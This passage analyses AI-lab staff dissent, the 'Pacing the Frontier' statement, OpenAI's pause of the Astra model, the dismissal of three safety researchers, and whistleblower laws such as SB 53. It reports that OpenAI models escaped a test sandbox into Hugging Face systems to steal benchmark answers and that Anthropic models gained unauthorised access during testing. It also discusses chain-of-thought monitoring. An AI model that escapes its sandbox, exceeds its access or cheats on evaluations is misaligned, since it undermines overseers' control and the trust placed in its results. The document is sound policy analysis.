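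The staff may have achieved more on legislation. They had also been disappointed by OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stricter bill, SB 315, which passed. Transformer reports that this reversal followed the staff's disappointment but doesn't establish that one caused the other. Either way, staff had changed, or helped to change, what OpenAI and its president said and paid for in politics. OpenAI didn't hold back a model, though the staff hadn't asked it to.

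### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing laboratories published a joint statement called Pacing the Frontier. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. It says that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. Its only request is for the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

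The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, if that became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down now, or ask the government to force one to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The reason for addressing Washington is the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a result worth 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a laboratory a better result whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and each gets 1. Employees who petition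 their own laboratory to slow down are asking it to accept 0 if its rival keeps racing.

If an inspector can detect racing and impose a penalty of 2, a laboratory that races alone gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by slowing down. One that races alongside its rival gets −1, less than the 0 it would get by slowing down while its rival races. Slowing down is now the better choice in both cases. The statement asks governments to help build something that would do the inspector's job. The difficult part is seeing what laboratories in several countries, including China, are doing.

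*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list of signatories, saved on the first day, with 1,134 names. The developer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. By the evening of 28 July, 546 people at Anthropic had signed, about 9.8 per cent of its staff, along with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces these estimates, which rely on LinkedIn for the size of each workforce, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

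Some signatories went well beyond the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. All three could sign because the text is so cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the caution was worth accepting to get so many important names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the statement played down the danger. He objected to the phrase "may need" and to opening with AI's potential benefits, which he thought no engineer would do when discussing a bridge that might collapse.

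The statement is closer to joint lobbying by an industry and its workforce than to dissent, because it objects to no company decision. Employees who signed it were agreeing with their chief executive, or at least with the company's published position. The share of Anthropic's staff who signed was about twice the share of Google's staff who opposed Maven, but the two figures measure different things. The Maven petitioners told their employer to give up a contract, while Anthropic's signatories asked someone else to act, and their employer had published research the month before pointing to the same need.

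The statement may still have helped people who wanted to object. Employees who had worried privately could see that hundreds of colleagues, and some of their bosses, shared the worry. A researcher who later asked to delay a training run could quote a principle that the chief scientist had signed. Even so, 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly one in four, withheld their names. Some may have worked for companies whose leaders had not signed, and others may just have disliked publicity, but the number suggests that quite a few did not feel entirely safe speaking about the subject.

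State legislators soon asked for more than the employees had. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to establish a pacing framework among themselves "immediately".

### Why OpenAI slowed Astra

OpenAI slowed down on its own less than two weeks after its staff and managers had signed a statement about how hard that was. Before the slowdown, the company disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. In early August, also before the slowdown, it evaluated an unreleased model called Astra.

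OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

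Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed more in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers looked for better evidence that the resulting model would behave as intended. New monitoring was also using about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

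OpenAI's stated reasons were the risk of cyberattacks, the Hugging Face incident and the need for stronger evidence of alignment. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also argued that without a pause, even more of its researchers would leave. Four people with senior responsibilities for ethics or safety had recently left OpenAI: Chloé Bakalar, Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal. If Freedman was right, the threat of what Hirschman called exit was helping to slow a model without anyone having to organise a petition.

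The idea is reasonable, since OpenAI's executives knew about the departures and at least 350 of their employees had just signed a public warning about the pace of AI. But Freedman was an outsider drawing an inference, and his argument about what would have happened without a pause isn't evidence of why executives chose one. The departures are also weak evidence, because people leave for many reasons and Axios does not connect any of the four to Astra.

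OpenAI's choice of what to pause fits its own explanation better than the idea that it mainly wanted to reassure its researchers. It stopped work that failed particular security tests, examined each task separately, and let some resume once the controls were in place. It could have reassured researchers much more easily by announcing a general slowdown. Its framework, which dates from 2023, also required suitable safeguards before development went further.

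A comparison with Anthropic also suggests that worried staff were not the main cause of OpenAI's pause. If they had been, Anthropic should have been at least as likely to pause, since a much larger share of its employees had signed the July statement. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after staff mistakenly gave them an internet connection. Yet a few days before OpenAI's second announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a model that had escaped its test environment and another that might be at the Critical level.

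Commercial pressure mostly favoured going faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion at OpenAI, according to ThePrint, and both companies were preparing to go public. But OpenAI had a commercial reason for caution, because a second escape just before a share sale could have been disastrous. It also had to consider the government, which had already forced it to delay part of the GPT-5.6 release.

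Staff probably contributed to the pause by doing their jobs. After the Hugging Face incident, researchers flagged further anomalies in a training run for a new model, and leaders then paused it, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026), which relays a story in TIME. Their warning concerned a concrete fault and came soon after a public embarrassment. With GPT-4o in 2025, testers had expressed only vague unease, and OpenAI went ahead.

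Employees also talked about the slowdown openly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said at a security conference in the week of the first announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". He was describing a policy, though, and there is no record of employees campaigning for one. The pause therefore doesn't belong on the outcome scale as a result of open dissent. Researchers' findings and an existing rule seem to have led to a pause that employees might otherwise have had to petition for.

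After a short delay, OpenAI released Astra in September. At first, it gave only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to their work. It later told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its rules on information, but it did not publish the details.

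Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. He said the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

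Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. A design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out would weaken this monitoring. On 1 September The Information had reported security concerns about a secret technique behind Astra, and rumours at OpenAI connected the three to the leak.

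Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied the allegation in a letter published on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the leak had damaged their own efforts and that they did not know who was responsible. By their account, Korbak had tried to follow company policy, which was still taking shape during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting, and the IT department had not ended that access when she told them she no longer needed it. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

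The letter is mainly about the people who still worked at OpenAI. Its signatories believed that the abrupt dismissals and the rumours had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They wrote that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" could now end a career, nobody at OpenAI could tell what was allowed. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with safety organisations. Wang went further on social media, telling former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". The three said that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken, which OpenAI denied (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

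A company in OpenAI's position has good reasons to be strict about information. The investigation concerned a model that had broken into another company, and careless sharing could have exposed weaknesses that attackers might use. An employer may also withhold details of misconduct partly to protect the employees. But OpenAI's silence makes its charge impossible to test, while each of the three has given a specific, checkable account of at least some of what happened. A colleague who read both sides would learn that contact with outsiders could be dangerous, but not which kinds of contact.

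The three had worked inside the channels that OpenAI provided for safety concerns. They had not organised a petition or publicly opposed a launch, so their dismissal was not simply punishment for open dissent. It may have a worse effect on other staff for that reason, because someone whose job is to talk to auditors assumes that doing so is safe, while an engineer who joins a sit-in knows she is taking a risk. Morrison's review found that silence depends most on whether people feel safe, so a company can stop hearing objections even if every dismissal was justified.

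OpenAI has since met part of the first recommendation. In mid-November it announced agreements for METR and three other organisations to work inside the company as independent assessors, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end the work with METR, but it did not. It is harder for outsiders to find out whether staff feel free to speak candidly to the assessors.

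The letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a phrase that OpenAI employees had posted in large numbers during the 2023 revolt, when it was a warning that almost the whole company might leave. This time there was no known strike or mass resignation, although 394 OpenAI employees had by then signed the statement on pacing, a term that Wang coined, according to the letter. Unlike in 2023, no one had offered all the employees another job, and the dispute did not threaten anyone's shares.

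### What is known of debate inside Anthropic

Safety researchers who disagreed with OpenAI's direction left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Altman explained the loss of such researchers by saying his "vibes" did not fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to a New Yorker profile quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

Far less has become public about internal disagreement at Anthropic than at Google or OpenAI, though the company made decisions that staff might have contested. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued, the world could become less safe. In August it argued against a pause for its most capable models. No staff petition against either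 decision has become public.

Anthropic's employees speak publicly about the dangers of AI. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). Such a statement from a senior employee about his own industry would be remarkable at most companies, but it is close to what Anthropic's founders say themselves, which makes it less useful as pressure. Executives who already agree that the technology could be catastrophic, and have decided to build it anyway, learn little from a colleague who tells them it is dangerous.

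The lack of public dissent could mean that staff mostly agree with the company, since many joined because of its approach to safety. It could also mean that managers settle objections early or that employees keep their disagreements confidential. Dianne Penn, a product manager, said the company was "deliberately more conservative" with one release in June, a safer version of its strongest hacking model. Staff may have argued for that caution, or executives may have chosen it without any argument.

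### Leaving in protest

The clearest objection from inside Anthropic came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety described a surge of public attention to AI risk afterwards. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

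On 8 October, within hours of the three dismissed researchers' letter, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave nearly the opposite advice, asking their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", which they can do most easily from inside the company.

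The case for leaving is strong. An employee who stays contributes work and credibility to a project she thinks may be disastrous, and lets the company say it employs people like her. She is also limited in what she can say. Coxon's warning probably reached many more people than an internal memo would have. And if executives have stopped listening, as some of Google's reviewers concluded over Bard, staying to object achieves little.

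When safety researchers resign, the company loses people who might notice a fault. Suppose ten researchers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous problem in a new model. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If five resign and the company does not replace them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Hirschman similarly worried that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which removes the people most likely to complain. The anomalies that preceded OpenAI's pause in August came to light because researchers were there to flag them.

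This calculation assumes that executives act on what researchers find. If they ignore every warning, the difference between 65 and 41 per cent doesn't matter. A researcher deciding whether to stay therefore needs to know how her company has responded to specific findings. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. It put a large training run on hold after researchers raised concerns, but less than two months later it dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons the two sides still dispute.

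Leaving can also have effects that the people who leave did not want. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and built a company that by August 2026 was earning more than OpenAI. They now set their own safety policies, which they could not do at OpenAI. But they also became the competitor whose progress gives OpenAI more to lose by slowing down, and competition led them to withdraw their own promise to pause.

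Coxon and Robinson resigned separately, and neither is known to have first offered to stay if the company changed a particular decision. In 2023, OpenAI staff had threatened to leave together unless a specific decision was reversed, and Microsoft had guaranteed them jobs. Safety researchers who wanted to make the same threat over a model would struggle to find a similar guarantee. The employers most able to hire them all are rival laboratories, which are building similar models, while nonprofits and government institutes could rarely match those laboratories' pay. The researchers could still make a conditional threat without a job offer, and a small group might be enough if the company could not finish its safety testing without them.

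## Secrecy at AI laboratories and protected ways to report, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can object to a model only if they know about it and are free to discuss it. At AI laboratories, staff outside a compartmentalised project may never hear of it, the public doesn't hear of models used only internally, and former employees may have signed away the right to criticise the company. Since 2024, legislators and companies have created protected ways for individuals to report dangers, but these only partly compensate for the secrecy.

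### OpenAI's information tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal controls. Employees could work only on projects they had specific clearance for, a practice known as "information tenting", according to The Decoder. The practice covered o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, which OpenAI developed under the codename Strawberry and released in September 2024. The people building it could discuss it only with colleagues who had access. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company vetted staff more closely.

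Only people with access to a secret project can question its launch or support a colleague who does, because nobody else knows about it. If 50 people have access and an engineer among them would sign a petition only after 60 colleagues had, she will never sign, even if everyone else with access agrees with her.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not tightening security in response to a specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. SiliconANGLE reports that the security work sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that it had allegedly trained on data from ChatGPT. No public evidence shows that OpenAI wanted to suppress dissent, whereas a source on Google's Dragonfly project said the project's leaders feared internal opposition above all.

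### Models used only inside the company

A laboratory may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, and the model can do harm during that period. OpenAI's Astra is the clearest example, because the public learned of its possible hacking abilities only when OpenAI disclosed them in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the company's statements that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face and that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Very few outsiders could check either statement.

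Staff who object to internal use of a model lack the outside pressure that helped the Maven petitioners if customers and legislators don't know the model exists. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, would have made developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

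### How OpenAI gave up its exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

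Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not enforce their promises or cancel their shares.

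Sayidali and colleagues attribute the retreat to media coverage. Anger among current employees probably contributed, because they held the same kind of shares and would face the same choice when they left. Their financial interests and principles favoured the same outcome, as they had in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to resign. If OpenAI had never used the power, it also gave up little by retreating.

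Other laboratories had similar terms. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Google took until November 2026 to promise UK staff that it would not enforce the lifetime non-disparagement agreement its employees sign. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who had spoken out despite the agreement, told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". The promise protects staff less than deleting the clause would, because they have to trust Google not to change its mind, and it does not cover staff outside the UK.

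### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

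- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing critics by withholding money they have earned
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- let staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other methods have failed

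A company would find the last request the hardest to accept, because the employee would decide for herself that other methods had failed, and she might misjudge the risk or publish something a rival could use. The signatories accepted that staff should start with a confidential process once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until then.

Former employees soon used their freedom to oppose OpenAI's planned restructuring, which would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business and needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that in April 2025 nine former employees, including Kokotajlo, joined a group of more than 30 experts in asking the two officials to stop it. Two weeks later, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would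 stay in control. A coalition of charities and unions had also objected, and Elon Musk was suing the company, so it is uncertain how much the former employees influenced the decision. But anyone bound by the old exit terms would have taken a serious financial risk by signing the letter.

### The case for secrecy

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in files that someone can copy. A thief can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copy. If Astra really could break into well-defended systems unaided, its theft would endanger many people besides OpenAI's shareholders. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to want such a model, and they can bribe, threaten or plant an employee.

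Trade secrets are even harder to protect, since an employee can remember an idea and take it to a rival. City AM put OpenAI's value at nearly $300 billion in mid-2025, and much of that depended on knowledge that competitors lacked. Keeping methods secret might also serve safety, because a laboratory with a comfortable lead can more easily delay a launch.

The chance that a secret leaks depends heavily on how many people know it. If each of them independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a year, a secret shared with 300 people has a 26 per cent chance of getting out that year (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). With 3,000 people, the chance is 95 per cent.

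Secrecy can also make researchers more candid about a model's faults, because they don't expect to see their words in a newspaper. A company needs that candor to fix the faults.

These reasons support some restrictions better than others. DeepSeek allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anyone with access to the public product can try this, so hiding projects from colleagues doesn't prevent it.

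### Hiding the purpose or only the details

Employees who are deciding whether to object to a project need to know what the system is for, who will use it, when the company plans to release it and who has reviewed the risks. They rarely need the system's weights or training methods. The engineer in the invented health assistant case had seen a launch date and some wrong drug doses, neither of which would help anyone copy the model. Google hid Dragonfly's purpose from staff, but for most products and contracts a company can protect its technical secrets without doing that.

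The distinction is less clear in research. The most valuable fact about Strawberry may have been that training a model to reason at length worked, and a plain description of the project would have given rivals a strong hint of this. In military work, the government may classify the purpose itself, so Google's staff can't learn how officers use Gemini.

If the arithmetic about leaks is roughly right, telling thousands of employees about a project effectively means telling the press. The company would lose the surprise of a launch and might have to defend a product it would later have dropped. These are real commercial harms, but they don't justify the level of secrecy that model weights need. A company could limit them by waiting to tell staff until it starts preparing the project for release, as long as that leaves enough time for objections.

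### California's SB 53

SB 53 protects some staff at companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

The whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, bars these companies from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the Act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. This definition of covered employees could include a large share of the workforce or only a small safety team, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

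The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A health assistant that gave wrong drug doses would not qualify even if hundreds of patients died, because giving wrong doses is not on the list and the deaths would be separate incidents.

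Other employees have some protection under an older California law, which covers anyone on staff who reports a breach of the law. SB 53 expands what they can report by barring large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from publishing materially false statements about catastrophic risks or ignoring their own published safety frameworks. An engineer at one of these companies could therefore report that her employer had broken its own rules, the kind of complaint that had worked for the privacy reviewers on Dragonfly.

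Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must give the person who reported monthly updates and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who wrote a report, and that nothing explicitly prohibits them from trying.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule is valuable because employees rarely have access to the company's reasoning, a point Sayidali and colleagues make about the OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode and lost her job in January 2026. A dispute over erotic chatbots, however, would be hard to fit into SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000,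 or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

Late changes to the bill removed whistleblower protections for contractors, whom laboratories often hire to probe models for dangerous behaviour. A critic quoted in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* said legislators had "winnowed down" the protections to certain people and threats. Some safety groups, including a few that AI companies fund, urged states to be cautious, arguing that heavy transparency requirements could hold back the leading developers.

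SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, so the law would not have solved his problem.

No court is publicly known to have ruled on the new section. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in a California court. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports his claim that xAI's leaders targeted him for trying to put guardrails on the chatbot Grok. This one-sided account shows at most that people are willing to sue over such dismissals. Staff may also be using SB 53's channels without public knowledge, because the California Legislature exempted whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law.

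### Protection in Europe and proposals in Congress

A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 these have included the AI Act. The directive covers current and former employees, contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. People can report inside the company or to a public authority, and in November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

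The EU directive covers more people than SB 53 and does not require a risk to threaten a minimum number of deaths. But a report generally has to concern a breach of the rules, so reports about a risky product that complies with the AI Act fall outside the directive. An engineer in San Francisco would also struggle to rely on it, because European countries apply it through their own employment laws. No staff at a leading AI laboratory are publicly known to have used it.

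The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of securities rules. In the one documented attempt to use securities law, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff, which they said discouraged reporting to regulators.

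In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report to regulators, Congress or their managers. They could report breaches of federal law, weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, and a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill comes closest to helping the invented engineer, because the danger would not have to be illegal or threaten 50 lives. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to go further.

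Senators were by then negotiating a broader bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election. If Congress later overrides state AI laws, staff in California could lose some of SB 53's protections unless the new law keeps or replaces them.

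### The companies' own policies and outside assessors

In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy for raising concerns. Staff can report suspected breaches of the law or of company policy to managers or through an anonymous hotline, and the policy recognises their right to go to regulators. The same month, Anthropic updated its safety policy to include an anonymous way to report breaches of it, and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Outsiders have little way of knowing how often staff use these channels or what happens to their reports.

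Whether employees can rely on a company policy also depends on how managers interpret it. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 had handled information in ways they believed the company allowed.

Outside evaluations depend less on an individual employee's willingness to report problems. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's November agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

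Assessors inside a laboratory can learn of models the public hasn't heard of. They can also publish without risking a career there, and staff may find it easier to answer an assessor's question than to start a complaint. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR is there with Anthropic's permission. A requested delay could also matter more than a redaction, because a report published a month after a hasty launch can't help anyone slow it.

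### Private reports and visible numbers

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks; other staff for breaches of law | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal channel |
| EU directive | Current and former staff, contractors, applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Company, public authorities, sometimes the public |
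| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, substantial dangers | Regulators, Congress, managers |
| Company policies | Mainly staff | Breaches of law or company policy | Managers, hotlines |
| Embedded assessors | Selected outside organisations | Whatever their agreements allow | The company, then the public, with redactions |
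| Open forum | Any employee with access | Anything the moderators permit | Colleagues, and executives who read it |

A whistleblower channel offers much better protection than an internal forum to an engineer who has found a specific danger. On Memegen, Google's internal meme forum, she posts under her work user name and has no special right to sue if the company punishes her. A whistleblower channel can also get her evidence to people with the power to act.

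But anonymous reporting keeps objectors unaware of one another. If 40 employees each file an anonymous report about the same model, the directors may learn that there were 40, while each employee knows only about her own. Directors may take the reports seriously, but they have less reason to fear a strike or a group resignation than if the 40 had found one another.

Quarterly reports to directors can also arrive too late to affect a launch. A concern that an employee raises just after one briefing could take about three months to reach the directors, but Google released Bard only 43 days after announcing it.

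Most of the objections that staff have raised since 2018 would not qualify for these protections. The Maven petitioners did not accuse Google of breaking the law, and the employee who called Bard "worse than useless" was complaining about a lawful but premature product. The proposed federal law might have protected the testers who found that Bard gave dangerous diving advice, if that counted as a substantial and specific danger, but it would not have protected someone who only thought Google should wait to release it.

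A company could combine some of the advantages of both systems by telling staff how many reports each project had received, without naming who made them. SB 53 doesn't require this. Even the number might reveal too much about a small secret project, but for a product the company has already announced, it would let colleagues see how many others were worried.
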